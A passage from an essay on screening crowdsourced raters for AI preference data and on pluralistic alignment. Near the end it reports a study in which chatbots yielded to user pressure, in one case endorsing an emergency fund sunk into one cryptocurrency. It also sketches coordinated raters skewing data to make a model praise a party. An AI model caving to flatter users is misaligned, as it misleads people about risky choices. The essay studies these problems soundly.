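
A rater who reads only half of the items is harder to catch. They would get 72.5% right and pass the 20-item test about 32% of the time. With 100 gold items and a pass mark of 80, they would pass about 6% of the time. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends a few tens of gold items, or up to a hundred, partly because raters can game a small set.

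These pass rates hold only if the gold items are undisputed. If four of the 20 are contested and the project records the majority's answer as correct, only 51% of dissenters would pass. With five contested items, only 11% would.

Liu and colleagues say that gold items in preference data should have answers that are certain and should look like the rest of the work. They suggest finding candidates by taking the comparisons a reward model is most confident about. In most of the six datasets they tested, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth.

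But a reward model can be confident even when people disagree. In the tests on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, reward models that give each response a single score were no better than chance at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts screen the candidates, which helps only if the experts would notice the dispute. Five randomly chosen people would all agree on a given contested item in the example about 27% of the time. A project should therefore choose panel members with differing views and keep only the items they all agree on.

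Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific. Some raters saw gold items chosen by this method, while others saw obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option." For each type of check, the researchers compared accuracy on ordinary items between raters who got every check right and those who missed at least one. The difference was larger for the hidden gold items. This makes sense because a rater can spot an obvious check, obey it, and go back to clicking without reading.

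However, accuracy on ordinary items presumably meant matching the dataset's labels, in which case a careful dissenter would count as a poor rater. The experiment supports hiding the checks but doesn't show that hidden checks avoid removing dissenters.

### Repeated items in a different order

A project can also check raters by showing them some items twice. In the example, a careful rater gives the same answer both times with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.91, whether they belong to the majority or the minority. If the careless rater decides afresh each time whether to read, the probability is 0.59² + 0.41², or about 0.52. If raters must match their earlier answers on at least 15 of 20 repeated items, about 99% of careful raters and 3% of careless ones would pass. This check doesn't require a known right answer, so the repeated items can include contested ones.

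Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this method with having an expert check a rater's work. Let η be the share of items that the rater handles carefully, and let δ measure how inconsistent the rater is even when careful. In their model, the probability of giving the same answer twice is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Nothing in this formula depends on what other people prefer. For an expert check, the probability that the rater and the expert agree is

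1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

where p and q are the probabilities that the rater, when careful, and the expert pick the first response. If a majority rater serves as the expert on a contested item, p is 0.05 for a dissenter and q is 0.95. A dissenter who reads everything therefore agrees with the expert only 9.5% of the time.

Expert checks also take a lot of work. Liu and colleagues calculated that, for three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 comparisons per rater to assess the rater reliably, because most comparisons were close. Repeats required fewer items under a wide range of conditions, but they assumed values for δ instead of measuring how consistent careful raters are.

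The order of the responses matters. A rater who always picks the first response looks perfectly consistent until the project swaps the order, at which point they choose the other response every time. Gold items and swapped repeats give different rater types these expected scores:

| Rater | Right on gold items | Same response, same order | Same response, order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rater | 95% | 91% | 91% |
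| Dissenter | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| Careless rater | 59% | 52% | 52% |
| Always picks the first response | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer response | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The scores for gold items apply when the right answer comes first in half of the items and is the longer response in half. Repeated items can't catch a rater who always picks the longer response, who may like detail or may be avoiding reading. Gold items can catch this rater if the shorter response is clearly right in some of them. They also catch a careful rater who has misread the instructions and marks the worse response every time.

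Raters may remember their earlier answers to repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between the two showings and using separate sessions where possible. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Repeating comparisons adds a modest amount of work, but many projects give each rater too few comparisons for the repeats to be useful. At the 8% rate, a MultiPref rater, with about 210 comparisons on average, would get about 17 repeats, while a HelpSteer3-Preference rater, with about 20, would get one or two. A project with so few comparisons per rater would have to give more items to fewer people, or use a supplier that tracks its raters across projects.

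### Time, reputation and behavior

The two responses about gold and silver necklaces total 409 words. Reading both takes about 100 seconds at 250 words a minute, so someone who answers in five seconds almost certainly hasn't read both. But a careful rater who dislikes long answers might choose the short one after a glance, and a careless rater can leave the window open while doing something else. Ghafouri and colleagues advise projects to flag unusually fast raters for review, which is safer than removing them automatically.

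A good record on a crowdsourcing site is weaker evidence that a rater is careful. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, eight Mechanical Turk workers labeled each post's position on Brexit. The researchers admitted only experienced workers with approval ratings of at least 98%, yet several of the most prolific labeled posts without reading them, either clicking at random or following a fixed rule. According to the paper, employers often avoid rejecting bad work because workers can retaliate with bad reviews.

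The researchers then removed workers who agreed with the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time. With three possible labels (for, against and neither), workers who click at random would agree with the majority about a third of the time, so this rule would miss many of them. It would also miss anyone who always chose "neither," the most common label by far.

Some behavioral measures are agreement scores in another form. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider ordinary chatbot users who occasionally choose between two responses. The company can't plant gold items or repeats, because users write their own prompts. Cai and Li propose generating one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, then inferring a user's attentiveness from how often they prefer the stronger model. If people in general prefer it with probability μ, a user with attentiveness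 η does so with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Suppose the stronger model always writes the response that the majority in the ten-rater example prefers. The ten raters choose it 87.8% of the time on average. The dissenter and the careless rater each choose it 59% of the time, so both get an attentiveness score of 0.09/0.378, or about 0.24. A filter based on this score would again treat them alike.

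### Written reasons

A written reason can sometimes show whether a rater misread the response or disagreed with it, which a vote can't. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used reasons to separate errors from legitimate variation. Four people with training in linguistics judged whether a statement followed from a passage, contradicted it, or did neither. They could give each item more than one label, with a one-sentence reason for each label, and wrote 1,933 reasons for 500 items.

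At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error only if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it. A dissenter could therefore keep a label that nobody else accepted.

One passage said that newspaper inserts might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece." One of four raters had labeled the statement that they can cost as much as $5 a contradiction, because the passage gives 5 or 6 cents. Two of the other three later accepted that reason, but the rater who gave it rejected it. The passage gives only a low price, so it doesn't rule out a higher one.

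Raters stood by 88.6% of the reasons they had written. The researchers classified 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) as errors under their rule. Removing these raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, but items still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each.

The researchers also tried requiring at least two of the other three people to accept a reason. This raised agreement further, to 0.69, but made the result depend on popularity again. Of the 153 rejected reasons for the label "neither," 92 had been rejected only by people who hadn't written them.

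*VariErr* also directly tests filtering by votes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how many people had chosen them. Only 42 of the 100 lowest-ranked labels were errors, so removing all 100 would have removed 58 labels that at least one person who chose them still defended. When they ranked labels by how many of the reasons given for them other people accepted, 47 of the lowest 100 were errors. When GPT-4 judged the same reasons, 46 were. Today's models might do better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

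The method is slow. Each person spent about 41 hours on the 500 items, so four people spent a combined 20 minutes or so on each item. At that rate, the 40,000 samples in HelpSteer3-Preference would take about 13,000 hours of work. A project could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of items. Asking only people who disagree with the majority would give dissenters extra work and show them that their answers were unusual.

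All four participants were presumably careful, so the study doesn't show how well the method detects careless raters. A careless rater could have a chatbot write a convincing reason. Rereading everyone's reasons might also persuade some people to abandon a defensible view. A second round also lets researchers estimate how consistent each person's answers are separately from how much people differ from each other, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyzes the same data.

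### A true label for each group

A project that has only the finished votes and can't go back to the raters can still use NUTMEG if it knows which group each rater belongs to. NUTMEG, a model by Ivey and colleagues, estimates a separate true label for each group. Like MACE, it gives each rater a competence and a guessing pattern. Competence is the probability that a rater gives their own group's true label on an item; otherwise, they guess according to their pattern. NUTMEG starts with all labels equally likely for every group.

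The fitting procedure searches for the competences and guessing patterns that make the observed answers most probable. It also gives a probability for each group's true label on each item. Its starting assumptions favor competences near 0 or 1, because raters tend to be either mostly right or mostly wrong.

In the ten-rater example, MACE would give a dissenter a competence of about 0.18. If NUTMEG knows who the two dissenters are and correctly recovers their group's labels, it would give each of them 0.90, because they match those labels 95% of the time. The careless rater still gets 0.18, because 59% of their answers match their own group's labels.

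The model also gives more weight to the more competent raters within a group. Suppose one minority rater with a competence of 0.90 chooses the direct answer and another with a competence of 0.18 chooses the refusal. If guesses are evenly split, the probability that the direct answer is the group's true label is (0.95 × 0.41)/(0.95 × 0.41 + 0.05 × 0.59), or about 93%.

In the simulation described earlier, NUTMEG estimated raters' competence more accurately than MACE. Its accuracy on the minority's labels fell by only about 4% on average as the rate of random labeling rose from zero to 25%. Its estimates of how often the groups disagreed were less reliable. They were too high when disagreement was very rare and too low when it was very common.

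NUTMEG works less well when few minority raters label each item. In a second simulation, it needed five labels per item to recover 92% of the minority's labels when the minority made up 30% of the pool. When the minority was 10%, it needed more than 15. With five labels per item, a 10% minority has no rater on about 59% of items. NUTMEG can fill these gaps using the minority's labels on other items that the majority labeled the same way, but the filled-in labels are guesses about how people who never saw the item would have labeled it.

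Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues grouped the raters in POPQUORN by gender, age, race or education, and trained models on NUTMEG's labels. For politeness, these models predicted the spread of each group's answers better than models trained on majority labels, MACE labels or individual votes. For offensiveness, the differences between models were not significant. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the groups did not differ systematically.

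NUTMEG also assumes that everyone in a group shares the same view. It treats someone who disagrees with most of their own group as careless, just as MACE treats a dissenter. This is a problem because demographic groups predict individual judgments poorly. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping raters by how they answer instead, but they did not test this. Such a method would have to avoid mistaking careless raters for a community, since raters who always press "no" on safety questions like those in DICES would agree perfectly with each other.

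### Is consistency a neutral filter?

Ghafouri and colleagues present evidence that removing raters who contradict themselves might favor some opinions over others. They split the raters in the PluriHarms dataset at the median of a measure of inconsistency, and the less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who applied this filter would get stricter training data without selecting raters by their opinions.

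This analysis, however, measured consistency within themes rather than across repeats of the same prompt. The researchers sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who rates five prompts about animal cruelty 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 may be carefully judging how severe each one is, while someone who rates them all 100 shows no variation. People who consider nearly everything in a theme very harmful have little room to vary, because the scale stops at 100. This could explain part of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm ratings.

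The changed verdicts are also hard to interpret. The appendix describes a simulation with panels of five raters per prompt. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%, or report how many verdicts would change if a random half of the raters were removed, so some of the changes may come from using fewer people. The simulation also removes half of the raters, which few projects would do.

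Ghafouri and colleagues show that a filter can shift the average judgment without using opinions directly. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so a project that checked only the demographic balance of its raters could miss the shift. The analysis doesn't show that lenient raters are careless, that strict raters are right, or that a test with repeated items would have the same effect. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

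Repeat consistency favors people with strong preferences. A rater who reads every item but chooses one response over the other only 70% of the time gives the same answer twice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and would pass the 20-repeat test only about 9% of the time. Typical careful raters may also fail often. An earlier study found that people contradicted themselves on about a quarter of repeated items, and 38% of raters with that error rate would fail the test.

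Projects can reduce this problem by letting raters declare a tie and by counting a reversal only when the rater had marked a clear preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest setting the threshold from repeated ratings of clear-cut items, which show how much attentive people vary on that task.

### A procedure for removing raters

A project that wants to keep dissenters could combine these checks as follows:

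1. Before labeling begins, have a panel with differing views answer the candidate gold items, and keep only those on which the panel is unanimous. Make sure that neither position nor length gives away the right answer.
2. Give each rater at least 20 gold items and 15 to 20 repeats with the order swapped, spaced well apart. Let raters declare a tie or say that they can't judge.
3. Flag anyone who fails either test. Have a person look at their response times, any written reasons and the items they got wrong before deciding whether to remove them.
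4. Keep agreement on contested items out of the decision.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 raters includes 150 careless ones like the one in the example. With the pass marks above, about 140 careless raters and almost certainly no careful ones would fail both tests. About 10 careless and 10 careful raters would fail only one, leaving the reviewer about 20 difficult cases. These numbers assume that careful raters have firm preferences and that careless ones click mostly at random, so a pool of real raters would produce more than 20 difficult cases.

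How many raters a project should remove depends on its evidence. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters if the project has only agreement-based scores. Failures on gold items and repeated items can justify removing more. But if a test flags a large share of the pool, the project should first check for a disputed gold item or an unclear instruction.

### Auditing the result

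After removing raters, the project can compare the spread of answers before and after. The items on which the spread narrows are informative. These are the expected entropies, in bits, for the ten-rater example, with the careless rater as an eleventh member in the second row:

| Raters removed | Shared items | Contested items |
|---|---|---|
| The two dissenters | 0.29 before, 0.29 after | 0.78 before, 0.29 after |
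| The careless rater | 0.41 before, 0.29 after | 0.81 before, 0.78 after |

Removing the careless rater mainly reduces the spread of ratings on items with an undisputed answer, while removing dissenters reduces it only on contested items. People running a real project don't know for certain which items are contested, but they can compare their gold items with the rest.

Removing any raters changes the results somewhat, so the project needs a baseline. It can remove the same number of raters at random, many times, and check whether the real filter had a larger effect. Removing two of the ten raters at random would leave an average entropy of about 0.76 on the contested items, compared with 0.29 after removing the dissenters. The same baseline works for the number of majority verdicts that change.

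The project should also count the people it removed from each demographic group and combination of groups, and again compare the counts with random removal. Such a count revealed the gender gap in DICES. The project should then check how many of its most frequent dissenters it removed, and how often the removed raters agree with each other on contested items. Careless raters who click at random agree about half the time. If the removed raters agree much more often, someone should reread their answers, because they may share a view or a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer response.

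All of this requires the project to keep the labels it filters out. It can leave them in the dataset, marked with the reason for removal and the evidence, and exclude them from training. Google's researchers did something similar with the raters who failed attention checks in their study of harmful images. The project can then reinstate anyone it removed by mistake, and other researchers can test better filters on real careless raters, which few datasets now allow.

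## Does selecting for agreement conflict with pluralistic alignment?

Pluralistic alignment aims to build models that serve or represent people with differing values, so a project must decide what its model should do when those people want different things. How much an agreement filter conflicts with this aim depends on that decision and on whether the project asks raters for their own opinions or asks them to apply a rule. Even a project that keeps every dissenter's votes can train a model that doesn't reflect them.

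### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for a model to be pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or in one response that combines them. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. Developers may rule out some answers for other reasons, such as safety. If asked about disciplining a pet, the model might give the case against all physical correction and the case for a mild tug on the leash.

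A steerably pluralistic model answers from whatever perspective someone specifies, such as a school of ethics, a political outlook or a culture. The answer has to follow from that perspective, so a model that only changes its tone when told to answer as a utilitarian doesn't qualify.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 20% of a country's adults would give the pet owner a list of acceptable punishments, the model gives one to 20% of the people who ask. Other researchers call this aim distributional alignment. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for uses like piloting a survey or simulating a population, but note that it may be a poor choice for customer support, where a company needs tight control over the model.

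Research on the three kinds of pluralism is uneven. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, found 29 papers that pursued one of these aims and tied it to the views of an identifiable group of people. They counted a paper once for each combination of aim and type of population, which gave 38 entries. Of these, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and four Overton pluralism.

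### What each form needs from the data

Overton pluralism needs examples of every reasonable view and a way to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and polling people on which groups of answers are reasonable. Steerable pluralism needs labels traceable to a person, a group or a value. Distributional pluralism needs answers from a known population in the right proportions, and filtering damages those proportions first.

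In the ten-rater example, 23% of the votes on a contested item favor the direct answer. If a filter removes one of the two dissenters, that share falls to 15% among the remaining nine raters. A model that matched the filtered data perfectly would already misrepresent the original pool. An Overton-pluralistic model could still learn that some people want the direct answer, and a steerable one could still learn from the remaining dissenter. If the filter removes the second dissenter too, the only votes left for the direct answer are accidental, about 5% of the total, and all three forms of pluralism fail.

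Leaving a careless rater in the pool distorts the result less on this item. Adding the careless rater from the example to the original ten raises the share for the direct answer from 23% to about 25%.

If a project had lost one of its two dissenters, its team could double the weight of the other and get back to 23%. But they would have to know that the missing rater held the same view, and demographic records don't predict that well. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that reweighting can't restore an answer that no longer appears in the data.

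Other controls do different kinds of damage:

| What the project does | Overton pluralism | Steerable pluralism | Distributional pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes some dissenters | Survives while someone with the view remains | Has fewer people to learn from | Gets the shares wrong immediately |
| Drops contested items | Loses the questions with several reasonable answers | Loses the items on which groups differ | Has no shares for the dropped questions |
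| Keeps only the majority label | Loses the minority's answer | Loses the record of who gave which answer | Treats every split as unanimous |
| Keeps soft labels without rater IDs | Survives | Loses the record of who gave which answer | Survives |

Dropping contested items especially harms steering. On the 60 shared items in the example, careful dissenters and careful majority raters prefer the same responses. A model trained only on those items cannot learn from them how the two groups differ, even if the project keeps all ten raters and their IDs.

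Unfiltered data would not be enough to produce a distributionally pluralistic model, because ordinary preference training tends to concentrate a model's answers on the highest-scoring response. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion surveys with people's answers, before and after post-training, which is all the training that follows the first stage. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For questions put to people in the United States, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. Both models are small and old, and the comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show how much of the change came from filtering.

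Selecting for agreement can also serve pluralism if it favors responses that people with opposing views accept. Sorensen and colleagues give the example of Community Notes, which moderates misinformation on Twitter (now X) by relying on consensus between users who often disagree. A project could look for similar agreement in preference data, but it would need the dissenters in the pool to know what they accept.

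### Disagreement as knowledge

Someone with no interest in pluralism still has reasons to keep disagreement. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, use the term "perspectival homogenization" for suppressing relevant disagreement without justification at any stage of building an AI system. They consider it an epistemic harm, because developers lose knowledge, and an ethical one, because the resulting errors often harm marginalized groups. Suppose a majority vote overrules the few raters who recognize a homophobic insult. The developers lose what those raters knew, and the trained classifier misses similar insults, which harms gay users.

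There are epistemic reasons to keep dissenting raters. People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge to a task, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Members of a marginalized group who have worked together to understand and resist their treatment may recognize harms that others miss. People who expect someone to challenge them give more reasons and look for more evidence. Also, if well-informed raters disagree about a certain type of post, a developer should be less confident in a system trained on those labels.

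Fazelpour and Fleisher stress that this applies to factual tasks as well as subjective ones. They describe an evaluator who notices a privacy risk in a model's output because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Her colleagues don't know about those datasets, so a majority vote would discard the finding.

Fazelpour and Fleisher state that some minority positions don't merit preservation. They argue that disagreement is most valuable when a task is complex or uncertain, or depends on experience that only some people have, and that differences in background may matter little for routine work. Projects, they say, should choose people for their relevant understanding instead of assuming that anyone from a marginalized group has it. They suggest working with community leaders and advocacy groups, asking raters to justify their judgments, and letting raters respond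 to each other.

Much of the supporting research is about groups whose members talk to each other, while most raters work alone. Keeping a lone rater's vote shows that people differ, but it doesn't provide the exchange of reasons that produces many of the benefits. However, votes cast after a discussion are no longer independent, which weakens the usual argument for trusting a majority. A project could avoid this by recording private votes before the discussion and revised votes after it.

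The guidance is also hard to apply when a filter runs, because a vote count doesn't show which dissenters have special knowledge. To find out, a project has to keep the votes and investigate.

### Datasets built to keep diverse views

A few preference datasets are designed to record a range of views. PRISM links each participant's profile to their ratings of chatbot responses in conversation. Unlike majority labels alone, such data can be used to steer models toward particular perspectives and to compare groups.

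Keeping individual ratings also let Ghafouri and colleagues find people who had contradicted themselves, which averages would have hidden.

Recruiting a varied group of raters is not enough, because they can choose only among the responses they see. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset. Suppose both responses to the pet question decline to give a list. The ten raters may agree strongly about which refusal is more polite, but the two who wanted a direct answer have no way to show it. The high agreement then comes from the narrow choice of responses, and no change to the rater filter would reveal the missing view.

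Anthropic used looser quality control for its 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness. According to Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the company let crowdworkers interpret both words for themselves. It chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, didn't filter them by agreement, and banned a small number whose work was very poor. Anthropic hoped that diverse data would be as valuable as a smaller, more heavily checked set. The looser control also let through many plain labeling errors, which Yeh and colleagues found in the dataset.

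### The case for requiring agreement

Some projects have good reason to insist that raters agree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive tasks, which survey raters' own beliefs, from prescriptive tasks, in which raters apply one belief set out in written guidelines. Descriptive labels suit a researcher studying what people find hateful, but a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones, because users could reasonably complain if its decisions depended on which moderator's opinions had shaped the system.

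Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
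| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the instructions probably caused the large difference. A filter requiring 85% agreement would pass a typical rater in the group with detailed guidelines and reject a typical rater in either of the others, even though all three groups came from the same pool.

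In a prescriptive task, disagreement points to a misapplied or unclear guideline, so agreement is a useful, if imperfect, measure of quality. Written guidelines are also much easier for outsiders to criticize than unexplained votes. If a company publishes its rule on pet discipline, for example, a dog trainer can object to a particular sentence.

Careful annotation procedures can reduce disagreement without removing any raters. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend practice rounds, short sessions, clear instructions and a small pilot study to find out why raters disagree. They treat disagreement on concrete tasks, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, as noise to remove. On tasks that depend on raters' beliefs and experiences, they would keep the disagreement but still try to reduce mistakes and confusion.

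They also warn against pushing agreement too far. Researchers at UCLA once tried to sort television shows by how violent they were, and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would recognize as a description of violence on television.

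In Kraus and Kroll's case study, participants disagreed substantially even after training and screening. The researchers were choosing between two filters that block controversial questions from reaching a chatbot. They took 50 questions from PRISM that only the stricter filter had blocked, and asked people whether each one called for a subjective or value-based answer. Participants trained on an example and a practice question, and the researchers excluded six of the 86 for failing an attention check. Krippendorff's alpha among the remaining 80 was only 0.21.

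The researchers then averaged the answers, found that most questions called for a subjective response, and chose the stricter filter as the better match for users' preferences. The survey doesn't support that choice, because someone can think a question calls for an opinion and still want the chatbot to answer it. The researchers used a careful method to reduce noise, but they asked about the wrong preference.

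### False, cruel and coordinated dissent

The strongest reason to limit disagreement is that some of it should not influence a model. One dissenter may sincerely believe that a dangerous dose of a drug is safe, and another may read every response carefully and prefer the ones that mock disabled people.

Coordinated dissent is harder to detect. Suppose 20 people join a project together to make its model praise a political party. They read every item, answer gold items correctly, and judge repeated items consistently. On contested items, they agree with each other far more often than random clickers would. They would pass the checks that protect honest dissenters, and an audit might mistake them for a group with a shared outlook.

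An agreement score doesn't reliably screen out false answers, cruelty or coordinated campaigns, because it depends on how many people hold a view. It would remove 20 campaigners from a pool of 1,000, but in a pool of 30 it would remove the other ten people. If most of the pool enjoyed cruel jokes, it would remove those who object. A developer can instead exclude false answers by checking the evidence, and cruel ones by stating a limit in the instructions. If the developer suspects coordination, it can investigate how people joined and whether their written reasons match. People can challenge these grounds for exclusion in a way that they can't challenge a finding that they disagreed too often.

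### Who wrote the rule?

Requiring raters to apply a rule moves the conflict to the people who write it. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a single belief to encode can disregard minority views if marginalized people have no part in the process. High agreement among the raters would then show that they understood the rule, but not whether the people affected by it would accept it.

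Coyne separates three roles that raters might have. They can extend the developer's judgment to cases its staff have no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority, like a small legislature representing the public, whose decisions the developer agrees to respect. Agreement checks make sense when raters extend the developer's judgment or report on facts, but not when they are supposed to represent a range of opinion.

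Raters hired because they agree with the developer cannot also represent the public. Coyne compares presenting their votes as the public's decision to laundering responsibility, because the developer appears to have handed a decision to other people while keeping control of it. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper avoids this fault by stating that the model reflects its researchers' preferences. But Coyne criticizes one of its instructions, which told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless." A rater could take that as a request to apply company policy, report what the community thinks, or give a personal opinion. If raters read it differently, some of their disagreement comes from the instruction.

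Rules also differ in how many cases they leave undecided. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic mostly explains why its Claude models should behave in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Two careful people can disagree more easily about a new case when they are applying an explanation than when they are applying a firm rule. When the guidance doesn't decide a case, raters fall back on their own views, as the group with only a short definition of hate speech seems to have done, and an agreement filter selects for opinion again.

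An alternative is to let a wider group choose the rules. In the original form of constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes the principles and a language model applies them when judging responses. Coyne describes a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group chosen to be representative selects the principles. People can then disagree while debating the rules, and the model's judgments can still be as uniform as the developer likes. But people can agree on a principle such as "avoid harm" and disagree about how it applies to the pet, so the debate would have to include some difficult cases.

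Raters usually have nowhere to record an objection to a rule, no matter who wrote it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters in most projects don't record which guideline they relied on for each label. The paper proposes recording the relevant guidelines alongside every label, which would help show whether a rater had overlooked a rule or interpreted it differently.

The project could record objections by adding a question about which response the rater personally prefers. The fourth rater on the pet item could answer that policy requires the response that declines, then add that they would rather have received the list. The project could still require high agreement on the policy answer and leave the personal preference unscored. If many raters objected to the same rule, the people responsible for it would find out.

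### Which population should a model match?

Distributional pluralism looks like the most faithful aim for projects that do want to represent opinion, but one problem is deciding whose opinion to represent. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose answers a general-purpose chatbot should match, and don't settle the question. It could match the world's adults, the residents of one country, or the people who use the product. Kraus and Kroll chose the product's users, so they recruited English speakers in six countries who had an undergraduate degree. That sample may suit an office tool, but it would be unrepresentative for a model that children and people without degrees also use.

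A model can match a population's overall answers while misrepresenting the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other answer yes. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages would still correctly predict 50% overall, but its prediction for each group would be off by 60 percentage points.

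A model can also omit a small minority's answer with little effect on its overall score. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group in which 70% choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and zero misplaces only a tenth of the total, but it leaves out an answer that one person in ten would give. They therefore recommend checking for missing answers separately from measuring the overall match.

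Looking at smaller groups reveals more of these errors but makes the estimates less certain. If a survey reaches 30 members of a group and 10% of the group holds some view, the standard error is about 5.5 percentage points, and the chance that nobody in the sample holds the view is about 4%. A project with many small groups would miss some of their opinions by chance, even before any filter removed a rater.

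### Should a model reproduce the spread of opinion on safety?

Matching the public's answers can be dangerous when the answer is an action. Suppose 5% of people think a chatbot should help with a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. A distributionally pluralistic model would help one time in 20. Someone who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting help at least once.

Sorensen and colleagues recognize that a proportional model would reproduce common opinions even when they are harmful. They suggest first limiting the model to reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism, and matching proportions only among those. This limit might leave a refusal as the only acceptable answer to the reactor request, but it would exclude almost no answers to the question about gold and silver necklaces.

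The limit also filters opinion, and it needs the same scrutiny as a rule that filters raters. It does less damage when the developer applies it only to the model's answers and not to the survey data. The data would still show that 5% of people disagreed, and someone could later check whether their reasons were better than the developer had thought.

Answers picked at random in proportion to public opinion serve users poorly, even when nobody is at risk. Someone deciding whether to physically correct a dog gains little from such an answer, especially if it doesn't mention that others disagree. A model can instead report that opinion is divided and explain why, using accurate data on how many people hold each view to inform the user rather than to choose which view to act on. Wu and Bodhwani draw a similar distinction between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act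 on those beliefs.

### Telling each user what they want to hear

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) object to measuring pluralism over all of a model's answers together, because a model could match a population perfectly and still never expose anyone to a different view. Suppose 80% of users express one opinion and 20% another, and the model agrees with whoever is speaking. Its answers split 80 to 20, exactly like the population, but each user sees only their own opinion repeated.

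Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 short conversations about health, money, politics and other subjects to test how readily models give way. In each, the user makes a debatable claim, then insists on it without new evidence. In one example, the user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The model first warns against the plan, but when the user complains that it is too cautious, the model replies that going ahead makes sense.

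| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 198 | 100 |
| Model moved toward the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Share of revisions made for a good reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Share of revisions that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |

Newer models have replaced both of these, and the conversations were a deliberate stress test. The user's claim was broadly correct in a third of the full set by design, so moving toward it was sometimes an improvement. The coders also had to record a revision as giving in whenever its basis was unclear, which would tend to make the figures for giving in too high, although the paper describes them as lower bounds.

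The study also tested only half of the objection. It showed that two models often yielded to pressure, but it didn't check whether either model's answers matched a population overall. Regardless of the experiment, though, a test that pools everyone's answers can't distinguish a model that shows people the range of opinion from one that flatters each of them.

Keeping dissenters in the preference data wouldn't solve this problem and could hide it. If people rate conversations in which they have stated their own opinions, majority raters and dissenters may both reward the model for agreeing with them. The ratings would then show little disagreement, and an agreement filter would remove little. Steerable pluralism carries a related risk, but the person openly chooses the perspective and can ask for another. A developer could test for flattery by giving the model the same question from users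 with opposing views and checking whether each answer covers the other side.

### A jury that votes on answers

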